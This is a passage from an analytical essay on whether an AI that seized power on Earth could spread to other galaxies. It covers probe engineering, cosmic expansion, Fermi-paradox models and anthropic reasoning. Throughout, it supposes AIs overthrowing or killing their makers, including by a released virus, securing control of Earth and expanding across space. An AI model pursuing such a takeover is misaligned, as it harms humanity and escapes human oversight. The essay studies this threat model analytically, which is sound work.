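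Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each launch speed to a rocket that can cope with it, and round the masses up:

| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
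| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 99% | none | 1 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant targets. Their energy needs are also the easiest to check by hand. At 99% of light speed, a 1-kilogram probe carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough for about 700 million such probes. Sending forty probes to each of 4.1 billion galaxies would take 165 billion probes, which would need about four minutes of sunlight at perfect efficiency. Since the collectors capture a third of the energy and the launcher wastes half of that, the probes would need six times as much, or 24 minutes of sunlight.

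With the 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably call this delay insignificant on a cosmic scale. But each fission probe would weigh over 500 million tonnes, and the fleet would need nearly 40,000 times as much uranium as they expect Mercury to contain. An AI that relied on fission would therefore need a small replicator to reach every galaxy directly.

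Rocket efficiency matters almost as much. If a fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, each probe would weigh 9,500 tonnes instead of 31. The collectors could still power the launches in under six days, but the fleet would need about a hundred times as much uranium-235 as Mercury is likely to hold. The AI could send fewer probes, aim each at a whole cluster of galaxies, and let them spread from there. The probes might also brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, which would take much less fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out such methods to keep their estimate cautious.

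### Dust, radiation and repair

At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe survives anything up to that and repairs the damage. To get one probe through, the AI has to launch about

e^(d × A × ρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies they work out that about 31 probes are needed, and round this up to 40.

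The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the dust density, so a modest error in the density can change that number enormously. With ten times as much dust, each of the furthest galaxies would need 31 to the tenth power probes, or hundreds of trillions, instead of 31. Armstrong and Sandberg say that it would then be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes ours and Andromeda. Their formula suggests that it would be easier than that. Even with ten times the dust, about three out of four probes would survive a trip of a hundred million light years. An AI could also make the longest journey in ten shorter hops, and would then need only about 31 probes for each hop, because the survivors can build a new fleet at every stop.

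The shape of the probe is a bigger worry. The formula assumes that the probe is packed tightly for the long coast, with a cross-section of one square centimetre. At that width, thirty-five tonnes of uranium would form a needle about 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more dust and need a shield. The paper mentions some possible shields, such as a light screen that flies ahead of the probe, but doesn't include one in the calculation.

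Cosmic rays do damage more slowly, by corrupting stored data and weakening materials. Olson points out that there is less gas, dust and radiation between galaxies than between stars, but that an intergalactic probe faces them for millions of years. He suggests adding shielding and periodically correcting the data. For example, a probe might carry three copies of its instructions and correct each digit by majority vote. If one digit in a thousand has gone wrong in each copy since the last check, about three in a million will be wrong after the vote. More frequent checks or more copies would reduce the errors further.

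Correcting data needs power and working electronics, though, and it doesn't mend a cracked seal. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert on the way to another star, they can probably stay inert on the way to another galaxy. This is the weakest step in their argument, because some kinds of damage take a very long time to show, and we can learn little from a 42-year flight about one lasting five million years. Humans have been launching spacecraft for less than seventy years, so nobody has relevant experience.

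### Crossing the Milky Way

Settling our own galaxy requires much less, and wouldn't require taking Mercury apart. At a tenth of the speed of light, a fission rocket could stop even the 500-tonne replicator with a total mass of about 6,300 tonnes. Launching it would take about seven years of humanity's present power use, which Ord gives as 12 trillion watts, again assuming perfect efficiency.

At Freitas's rate of 500 years per copy, thirty-seven doublings would produce a probe for every star in 18,500 years. Crossing the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, would take a million years at a tenth of light speed. People usually conclude that travel time, rather than copying time, limits how fast probes could spread.

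That is right only if the probes travel far between stops. Suppose they fly 50 years to the next star, five light years away, and build there for 500 years before going on. Crossing the galaxy then takes 20,000 such steps, or 11 million years. With hops of a thousand light years, it takes a hundred steps and about 1.05 million years, but each probe has to survive 10,000 years in flight. An AI that can't build such durable probes can still settle the galaxy in short hops. Even 11 million years is only about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, which makes the absence of alien probes puzzling.

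A probe needs to travel at about 0.2% of light speed to escape the Milky Way from Earth's position, according to Ord, so one fast enough to cross the galaxy in a million years can also leave it. At a tenth of light speed, it would reach Andromeda in about 25 million years.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Gravity holds the Local Group together, but the space between groups of galaxies is growing, and the growth is speeding up. On the standard model, Ord says, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, a beam of light would cover less of the map in each period, because every light year on the map stretches into two, then four, then eight. If distances were already doubling at that rate, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next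 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is 16.5 billion, because space is currently growing a little faster than it will in the long run.

Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away are now receding faster than light. Ord notes that light leaving today will still reach some of them, contrary to a common belief. The expansion of space carries the light along too, once it has entered the space in between.

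A probe that averages half the speed of light gets half as far as light would. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the probe can reach an eighth as many galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, it can still reach a thousandth as many, or about 20 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

That assumes the probe keeps up its speed, but the expansion of space gradually slows any coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. This is partly why Armstrong and Sandberg find only 116 million galaxies within reach at half the speed of light, though they also count only bright galaxies. Their probes coast about 4 billion light years. Probes this slow could travel about 8.25 billion light years, and cover more than eight times the volume, if they stopped repeatedly to get back up to speed. Flying straight to each galaxy is still quicker for near targets.

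Even at close to light speed, machines would need 30 billion years to reach half the reachable galaxies and about 100 billion years, several times the present age of the universe, to reach 99% of them. Olson estimates that colonies in seven out of eight of these galaxies could never get a message home, because it would have to cross the growing distance a second time. An AI that wants its colonies to send something home could therefore use at most an eighth of the galaxies it could settle.

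All these distances depend on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, Ord expects roughly the same picture, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w is above −1/3, there is no limit to the number of reachable galaxies, although most matter might decay before the probes arrived. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so an AI would have far less time.

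### What a delay costs

About three of the 20 billion galaxies still within reach move out of reach every year, a loss so small that it gives an AI little reason to hurry. By Ord's figures, a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and a century's delay loses about 300 galaxies, or one part in 50 million. An AI could wait 50 million years and lose only 1%, though it would lose about a fifth if it waited a billion years.

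Suppose the AI could launch now at 50% of light speed, or spend a century on better engines and launch at 51%. The extra speed would put about 6% more galaxies within reach, since 1.02 cubed is about 1.06. That gain is about three million times the number of galaxies lost by waiting a century. The later probe would also reach Andromeda nearly 100,000 years sooner. Waiting is less attractive if a rival might launch in the meantime, but the expansion of space alone gives an AI almost no reason to rush. It could spend centuries testing its probes or securing its control of Earth and still reach almost every galaxy it could have reached by launching now.

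### Minds that think a million times faster

A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year every 32 seconds. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so even if a probe travelled there at almost the speed of light, such a mind on Earth would experience 4.2 million years before the probe arrived, or 42 million if the probe travelled at a tenth of light speed. Time runs about seven times slower on a probe at 99% of light speed, but a mind this fast on board would still experience around 600,000 years if it stayed awake.

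Some people conclude that fast minds would stay at home for as long as they could keep making better chips, because that would increase their computing power faster than space travel would. A colony at the nearest star might double an AI's resources after several decades, if the probe survived. If the AI could instead double the computing power of its machines every two years by improving their design, it would have about two million times as much after 42 years.

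That argument holds only while the chips keep improving. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can support, and an AI near that limit can grow further only by obtaining more of both. It could also send out probes while still improving its chips, since a few probes would use a tiny share of its energy.

The AI can switch off the probe's mind at launch and set a timer to wake it on arrival, so that the trip seems to take no time. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the contents of their probes to be inert in transit anyway. The minds at home can do other things while the probe travels.

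Subjective speed would matter more if the AI discounted the future by the time it experiences. At 1% per subjective year, something ten hours away would be worth about a hundred-thousandth of the same thing now, so the AI would never try to reach another star. But it would hardly try to take over either, because a plan that took one month would feel like more than 80,000 years of waiting. An AI that did take over can't have been so impatient, unless it was running slowly at the time and only sped up afterwards.

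## Check the claim against a sky with no visible expansion

If machines can cross the galaxy in one to eleven million years, an AI that overthrew its makers a hundred million years ago has had plenty of time to reach us. The Milky Way is around ten billion years old, long enough for many such takeovers. Yet nobody has found a probe in the solar system, and astronomers know of no galaxy where someone is obviously using the stars. Either almost no AI has begun to spread anywhere near us, or those that have are hard to notice.

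### Hart, Tipler and their critics

The argument predates the worry about AI. In 1975 Michael Hart took the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth as a sign that none ever set out. According to Centauri Dreams, his slowest estimate for spreading through the galaxy was only 2 million years. Frank Tipler strengthened the case in his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* by proposing that self-copying probes could do the travelling.

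Kipping names the resulting conjecture after both of them. The first part is that nobody has ever released an aggressive self-copying machine in our galaxy, since its descendants would have reached us by now, and the second is that no other advanced technological species has ever arisen in the galaxy. The second part follows only if such species eventually release these machines, and a species might prefer to stay at home.

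AI makes it harder to explain the lack of visible expansion by supposing that civilizations stay at home, because a species that stays at home can still lose control of an AI that expands. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that advanced aliens tend to be monks who have given up all worldly gain. If a few of them carelessly design a superintelligence that seeks resources, the accident could still be one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

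Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 with several other explanations for the lack of visible expansion. Older civilisations might have deliberately left the solar system alone because intelligence was evolving here. Some might have built machines that destroy self-copying probes. Civilisations might also spread slowly and unevenly, leaving gaps, and we might live in one of them.

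Later work has weakened these replies, as Kipping recounts. The solar system would be spared for long only if everyone in the galaxy followed the same policy, even though a message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Duncan Forgan modelled the predators and found that they generally don't reduce the probe population by much. Gaps are also less likely if the settlers are machines, which don't need habitable planets.

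One civilisation that expands is enough to fill the galaxy. If a thousand civilisations each independently had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need every civilisation to make the same choice. Such an explanation is believable only if something forces that choice on all of them. A physical barrier to interstellar travel would do that, but a widespread preference for privacy wouldn't.

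### Why deadly AI does not explain the silence

Some people suggest that we see no signs of aliens because civilisations build AI that kills them, but this works only if the AI doesn't then expand. If it does, the sky should be full of machines instead of aliens, and their absence is just as puzzling.

Once built, an AI could easily spread through the universe, so whatever keeps the universe empty (the Great Filter) must act before anyone builds one. If AI is easy to build, humans are already close to that point, and the filter must lie behind us. The filter can lie ahead only if AI is hard to build, which would leave a long time in which we could still fail. That possibility has become much less plausible as AI has improved.

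A third possibility is that civilisations destroy themselves just before they build AI, perhaps with engineered diseases. This would require nearly all of them to discover the fatal technology at that stage, and there is no obvious reason why different species would invent things in the same order. The dilemma also assumes that an AI able to expand would do so, so it doesn't apply to an AI without that goal.

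Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, nevertheless proposes AI as the filter. Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so a civilisation will probably meet superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, and would then last only 100 to 200 years as a technological society. Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that develop planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by how long a technological civilisation lasts. With optimistic values, a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century, so only one or two would exist at any given time, and we shouldn't expect radio telescopes to have found them.

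Garrett grants that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. The proposal therefore works only if the disaster also destroys the machines, and Garrett concludes that it ends both the biological civilisation and its successor. A nuclear war started by AI-run weapons might have that effect, because the AI would lose its power stations along with its makers. In Garrett's other example, a superintelligence releases a deadly virus to get rid of its makers. The virus would leave the computers unharmed, so the AI would outlive its makers unless it still needed them to run the power stations.

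For AI to explain the silence, the machines must also fail to survive and spread nearly every time. At a rate of one civilisation per century, fifty million would have arisen in the Milky Way over the past five billion years. If one in a million of them left behind an AI that survived and spread, about fifty waves of machines would have set out. For even odds that there were none, the chance of a civilisation leaving behind such an AI would have to be no higher than about one in 70 million. Garrett mentions that biologists often assume far smaller values for the chance that life and intelligence arise. If they are right, the galaxy could be silent whether or not AI is deadly, so an AI filter wouldn't be needed to explain it.

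The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio have suggested that AI may not be expansionist, because natural selection didn't shape it. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to stay put afterwards. That is fair in most cases, but an AI with a small, local goal might kill its makers for its own safety and have no use for a second star. Rees and Livio's suggestion can explain why we see no expansion only if every AI that ever took over was of this kind or failed for some other reason.

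### Kipping's model of spreading machines

Machines that can cross a galaxy can usually leave it too, so the puzzle extends far beyond the Milky Way. Tipler thought that most of the universe should be full by now, but never did a calculation that allowed for the expansion of space. Kipping does one with as few assumptions as possible. In Kipping's model, a galaxy occasionally produces a wave of machines that spreads in all directions at a constant speed. Any galaxy the wave reaches stays occupied for good and no longer produces observers like us.

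The model has three parameters. The spawn rate λ is the chance per billion years that a galaxy starts a wave of its own. The front speed u is how fast the edge of the wave passes the galaxies around it. The third is the earliest time at which waves can start. The share of galaxies that machines have filled by today is then

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now. Rain on paving stones follows the same rule. If an average of one drop has fallen per stone, e^(−1) of the stones, or about 37%, are still dry.

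X has one part for waves that start in the galaxy itself and another for waves that arrive from outside:

X = λT + (4π/3) × λ × n × ∫ r(t′)³ dt′

Here T is the time since waves could first start and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The distance r(t′) is how far a wave launched at time t′ has travelled by today, on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. A wave launched at t′ can have reached us only if it began within r(t′) of us, so the volume of a sphere with that radius, times n, gives the number of galaxies it could have come from. The integral adds these up over all launch times, from the earliest possible one until now. The expansion of space comes in through the distance:

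r(t′) = ∫ u / a(t) dt, taken from t′ to today

where a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t compared with today. When the universe was half its present scale, a wave covered twice as much of the map each year.

Kipping chooses a start time by looking at old planets. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Earth then took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Adding the two gives a cautious start at 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. But it would be surprising if Kepler-444 were the oldest such system and Earth the fastest to produce a technological species, so Kipping considers a start at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang more realistic.

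These are the rates at which the universe would be half full today:

| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Galaxies that have ever started a wave | Stars that have ever started a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 quintillion |

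The last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand because a wave that moves ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume.

We can roughly check the middle row by hand if we ignore the expansion of space. The second part of X then becomes (π/3) × λ × n × u³ × T⁴. Kipping uses one galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs, where a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years. A front at a tenth of light speed covers about 31 megaparsecs in a billion years, and T is 9.3 billion years, so X is about 2.3 million times λ. The universe is half full when X is 0.69, which makes λ about 3 in 10 million per billion years. Over 9.3 billion years, about one galaxy in 350,000 must therefore have started a wave. Kipping's figure is lower, at one in a million, because galaxies used to be closer together and the early waves reached more of them.

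Unless the true rate falls within a fairly narrow range, the universe is either mostly untouched or almost entirely taken. At a tenth of the half-full rate, machines would occupy about 7% of galaxies. At ten times the half-full rate, about 0.1% of galaxies (one half to the tenth power) would be unoccupied.

The rate covers every wave of machines, whether their makers launched them on purpose or lost control of them. It also combines the chance that a civilisation arises with the chance that its machines spread. If every galaxy has had one technological civilisation, and the universe is less than half full, fewer than about one civilisation in a million has led to expansion at a tenth of light speed. If only one galaxy in ten million has had a civilisation, every one of those civilisations could have ended in an AI takeover followed by expansion, and the universe would still be about 7% full.

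The model is deliberately crude, assuming that the spawn rate never changes, no wave dies out, and all waves move at the same speed. A bigger difficulty is that even a universe that is 99.9% full has gaps, and anyone like us could evolve only in those gaps. How far this undermines the limit depends on how one counts observers. Under one method, the most likely filled share is about 63%.

### Grabby aliens

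*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) goes further and estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, lasts, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there.

The argument starts with the puzzle of why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. It assumes that evolution has to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all n steps in the time available is then proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so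 nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future around small, long-lived stars.

Grabby civilisations would explain this. Once they have filled the universe, no empty regions are left, so any civilisation that arises in one must do so early.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Earth is habitable for complex life for 5.4 billion years. If there were n hard steps, the time before the first and the time left after the last should each be about 5.4 billion years divided by n + 1. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen steps, but Earth has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. They use six in their model as a cautious middle value. They estimate the birth rate of grabby civilisations by treating our own date as typical of the dates when such civilisations begin, and the civilisations'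 expansion speed from the fact that we don't see any.

The result resembles the middle row of Kipping's table, with the universe about half full and roughly one origin per million galaxies. But Kipping picks the half-full point as a threshold and asks what it would take to reach it, while Hanson and colleagues claim that we are near it. The civilisations in Hanson's model also expand much faster than a tenth of light speed. They haven't filled the universe because most of them start late, following a steep power law.

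Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps in 2025, and Kipping considers the grabby-aliens model's dependence on them a weakness. Hanson and colleagues find that humans need not be surprisingly early if there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years. If humans aren't surprisingly early, grabby civilisations might still exist, but there would be much less reason to believe in them. Kipping's thresholds would still hold, because they don't depend on the number of hard steps.

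If Hanson and colleagues are right, an AI from Earth would face competition. They expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies and to meet its first neighbour in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is about 0.15% of the 20 billion Ord considers within reach. Machines might well fill the reachable universe, but most of them wouldn't descend from anything built on Earth.

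The model also links the number of civilisations to the fraction of ordinary ones that become grabby, which is one in R. R has to be above ten thousand for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. It has to be above ten million for us to expect one that is active now, even if such civilisations last a million years. Someone who thinks that a civilisation like ours usually ends with machines spreading across the galaxies, under human control or not, should therefore expect that the Milky Way had no civilisations before us.

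### Machines that stay at home

In other explanations, machine civilisations may be common but choose not to spread. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations will hand their biggest decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for anyone else. Ivliev (2026) summarises and answers his argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov thinks that the wish to settle the galaxy comes mostly from prestige and romance, and that a rational AI would drop it. Ivliev agrees about prestige but points out that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve anything at all has a reason to keep a backup at another star, and the resources needed for a small probe are negligible compared with the value of what it protects.

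A backup also carries risks. Sagan and Newman warned that self-copying probes could spread dangerously through the galaxy, and that wise civilisations would avoid them. Ivliev answers that an AI could limit the number of copies, or send probes that can repair themselves but not reproduce. A cautious AI could take these precautions, but other AIs might not.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives two other reasons for restraint. One is that extra resources bring less and less benefit. Among humans, for example, life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. The other is that evolution often favours cooperation, especially where everyone is safe and rich, and should do so for AIs too. A cooperative AI would need a good reason to do something as drastic as taking over a galaxy, and the benefits might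 always be too small to give it one.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling. Going from one star to two adds about 0.69, and so does going from one galaxy to two. So if an AI with logarithmic returns thinks a second star is worth a probe, it should think a second galaxy is worth one too, apart from the longer wait. It would stop at one galaxy only if its goal could be fully satisfied or if it disliked expansion more as its territory grew.

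These AIs have just seized power from their makers, so cooperation is an odd thing to expect from them. Cooperation also benefits an AI only if there is somebody to cooperate with, and the first AI in a galaxy may be alone. Any others could punish an AI that grabs too much only if they were close enough to stop its probes, and then their own machines should be nearby.

Vallstrom anticipates the objection that some civilisations would be exceptions, and suggests that all old societies and AIs behave alike because they face the same evolutionary pressures. But evolution also favours whatever spreads. Hanson and colleagues point out that even a tiny share of civilisations could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe if they expanded. Vallstrom has written a program that plans how to colonise the Milky Way quickly. Shared pressures would have to be remarkably strong to stop every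 civilisation from carrying out such a plan for billions of years.

Some authors expect advanced minds to pack their computing into a small space, or to sleep until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Ivliev replies that an AI could do either and still send out a few backups. An AI that plans to sleep for billions of years would also want to make sure nobody takes its stars in the meantime.

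### Machines we would not notice

Machines could also be here without our knowing. Ivliev describes an expansion that uses 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of light speed. Each has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply in a few hours. By launching one probe a year, a civilisation could send one to each of ten thousand nearby stars in ten thousand years. If every successful probe sent out two or three more, the number of outposts would reach between a million and a billion within a few million years. These outposts would use little power, signal rarely and avoid living planets.

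Astronomers would have trouble seeing any of this. Their best search for spreading machines looks for waste heat, because anything that runs on starlight must give the energy off again, mostly as infrared. A survey using data from the WISE space telescope found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight. That rules out neighbours with such conspicuous energy use, but the ​survey can't detect a dormant probe on the Moon. *Interstellar Probes* (Centauri Dreams) remarks that much of the solar system hasn't been searched yet.

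Ivliev concludes that the galaxy is not full of hidden machines. If even one old civilisation within reach had started running industry in space by AI, its probes should have arrived, and he thinks the simplest explanation for their absence is that none did. Hiding, like restraint, fails as a general explanation because every expanding AI would have to do it. An AI maximising paperclips would have no reason to leave the energy of a hundred billion stars unused, except perhaps to avoid attracting a stronger rival.

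A year after proposing AI as the filter, Garrett offered an explanation in which advanced civilisations are abundant and long-lived. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that they improve their technology so quickly that we can detect them only briefly. The time for which they are visible is

τ = ln(K₂ / K₁) / α

where K₁ is the level at which we can first detect a technology, K₂ the level at which we no longer can, and α the rate of growth. Garrett takes K₂ to be a million times K₁. If technology doubles every hundred years, the civilisation is visible for about 2,000 years. If it doubles every year, as it might with AI in charge, that falls to about 20 years.

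This may well explain why nobody has picked up a radio signal. Human broadcasting has moved from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak, directed ones within fifty years. Garrett acknowledges, though, that some beacon might go on transmitting for thousands of years after its builders had switched to something else. Better technology also doesn't hide a galaxy's worth of machinery, which still has to get rid of its heat, and Garrett recommends looking for that heat. And it doesn't explain why no machines have come to the solar system and started using it.

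### Fronts too fast to see coming

Machines that travel almost as fast as light would give us little warning for the length of their trip. Leaving aside the expansion of space, light from a launch a billion light years away reaches us after a billion years. Machines travelling at half the speed of light arrive a billion years after that light, but at 99% of light speed they arrive only about 10 million years after it.

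The machines' speed affects who gets to see them. The machines have taken a share of the places that light from the launch has reached by a given time, equal to the cube of their speed as a fraction of light speed. At half the speed of light, 87.5% of those places can still see the front approaching, compared with 27% at 90% of light speed and 3% at 99%. So if expansion is very fast, most places either can't see it yet or no longer have anyone like us to see it. Olson concludes that surveys of the sky would be unlikely to find anything in such a universe, even if machines had already rebuilt a substantial part of it. Hanson and colleagues use the same effect to argue that grabby civilisations spread at more than about a third of light speed, and probably much faster.

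A slow exception would be a problem for this explanation too, since its machines would be visible for billions of years. But faster expanders take most of the territory before slow ones get there. Of the ways to reconcile widespread machines with an empty-looking sky, this one requires the least agreement among expanders. It needs only a physical speed limit that engineers can get close to and a reason for every expander to hurry.

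Fast expansion fronts can explain an empty sky only if machines weren't common nearby and the fronts began far away and fairly recently. A front that started anywhere in the Milky Way at 99% of light speed would reach us within about 100,000 years, so any that started before then should already be here.

An AI from Earth could therefore run into neighbours that nobody had seen. Seeing them beforehand might not help much. Olson calculates that a single expanding civilisation, at almost any plausible distance, would limit how far we could expand even if we noticed it at the moment it set out. At speeds above about three quarters of light speed, two such civilisations in different parts of the sky would probably limit our expansion in every direction.

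### What the silence says about an AI from Earth

Evidence that few machines have spread from elsewhere is a weak guide to what an AI from Earth would do, because there may have been hardly any civilisations to build them. The more civilisations we thought the galaxy had, the better a guide it is.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AIs which take over usually expand. You also think there is a 90% chance that the galaxy has had many technological civilisations, with plenty of takeovers among them, and a 10% chance that it has had none. If the galaxy had been crowded and its AIs usually expanded, we should see their machines. We see none, so the most likely remaining case is a crowded galaxy whose AIs did not expand. Your estimate that AIs usually expand should therefore fall from 50% to about 9%. If you had put the chance of a crowded galaxy at only 10%, your estimate should fall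 only to 47%.

Nobody knows which starting point is right. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran the Drake equation many thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges. The main version gave a 36% chance that the Milky Way has no detectable intelligence, either biological or artificial. When De Visscher made the origin of life much less likely, the chance rose to about 95%. With those figures, the calculation above lowers the probability that AIs expand to 26% in the first case and 49% in the second. The silence is therefore serious evidence against expansion if someone is confident that life starts easily, and almost no evidence otherwise.

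How much the empty sky tells us about an AI from Earth also depends on why we see no expansion. If life rarely starts, or rarely becomes intelligent, Earth has already passed that obstacle, and it wouldn't slow the AI. If probes always break down between the stars, the AI's probes probably would too. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would make a crowded galaxy more likely, and so give us more reason to suspect that something stops machines from spreading.

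The calculation assumes that if machines had filled the galaxy, we would be here to see them. But they might have used Earth for raw materials before humans could evolve, in which case we would not exist to observe them.

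## Choose which observers count as "us" and see what follows

Only observers whom machines have spared see an empty sky, so their observations are a biased sample. A telephone poll is biased in the same way, since it can't reveal the opinions of people who have no telephone, as Neal points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

Our place in time also looks odd. About 109 billion humans have lived so far. If an AI takes over and fills even one galaxy with thinking machines, nearly every mind in the history that began on Earth will be an AI that exists long after us, yet we find ourselves human and very near the start.

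The puzzle arises even if we ignore the future. According to *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, an infinite universe would already contain some civilisations that have spread across their galaxies, and no more than one observer in a billion would belong to a civilisation like ours. Either that picture of civilisations has an important flaw, or something is wrong with expecting to be typical.

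### Reasoning as a random observer

Bostrom stated this expectation precisely as the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, counting only observers who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among. People often reason this way. For example, someone who doesn't know their blood type can assume it is probably a common one.

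It is less obvious that the rule should cover people who haven't been born yet. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) defends including them with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people in one century each receive an emerald, and five thousand people receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose, so you should bet on it too. This reasoning holds even though the five thousand don't exist yet if you are one of the three.

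The Doomsday Argument, which Leslie also defends, applies SSA to the whole of human history. If N humans will ever live, your chance of having any particular place in the birth order is 1/N. Your place, around the 109 billionth, is therefore more likely if N is small, and learning it should move you towards smaller totals. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) works this out for someone who starts by considering every order of magnitude for N equally likely. If n people have been born so far, the chance that the total will reach N is about n/N, which gives about a 1% chance that more than 11 trillion humans will ever live.

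The most common reply is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that you should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Neal makes it easier to accept with an everyday example. Someone recruits you for an experiment that, as far as you know, could have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. An experiment with 20 subjects is 20 times as likely to include you as an experiment with one, so being recruited is evidence that there are many subjects. People who accept SIA treat their own existence as similar evidence that there are many observers in their situation.

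### One history, two reference classes

These numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that if an AI takes over, there will be 10¹¹ humans in all, about as many as have lived already, followed by 10³⁰ AI minds. That is about 500 million minds for every star in the reachable universe. If no AI takes over, there will be 10¹⁶ humans and no AI minds. Reaching 10¹⁶ humans would take 77 million years at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. You start with even odds on the two outcomes, and then take into account that you are one of the first 10¹¹ humans.

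| Reference class | Size if AI takes over | Size if it doesn't | Odds under SSA alone | Odds under SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI minds | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 1 against takeover | even |
| Humans only | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵ to 1 for takeover | even |

Under SSA, the chance of being among the first 10¹¹ humans is 10¹¹ divided by the size of the class. If the class includes AI minds, that chance is 10⁻¹⁹ with a takeover and 10⁻⁵ without one, a ratio of 10¹⁴ in favor of no takeover. If the class excludes them, the chance is 1 with a takeover, because there are no later humans, and still 10⁻⁵ without one. Excluding AI minds from the class therefore shifts the odds toward takeover by a factor of 10¹⁹, even though the two futures are the same.

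SIA cancels both shifts. If the class includes AI minds, SIA first makes takeover 10¹⁴ times more likely, because a takeover leads to 10¹⁴ times as many observers. Finding yourself among the early humans then exactly reverses this. Neal proves that the same cancellation happens with any class that includes everyone who could have your evidence. The size of the class multiplies the probability at the first step and divides it at the second, so the result depends only on the number of observers with your evidence, which here is 10¹¹ whether or not an AI takes over.

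The odds against takeover depend only on how many minds there are. SSA would count just as heavily against a future in which humans stayed in charge and created 10³⁰ digital minds themselves. SSA most favors an early end with nothing afterwards. If an engineered disease kills everyone next year and leaves no working AI, we are certain to be among the first 10¹¹, whichever class we choose.

### Which AI minds to count

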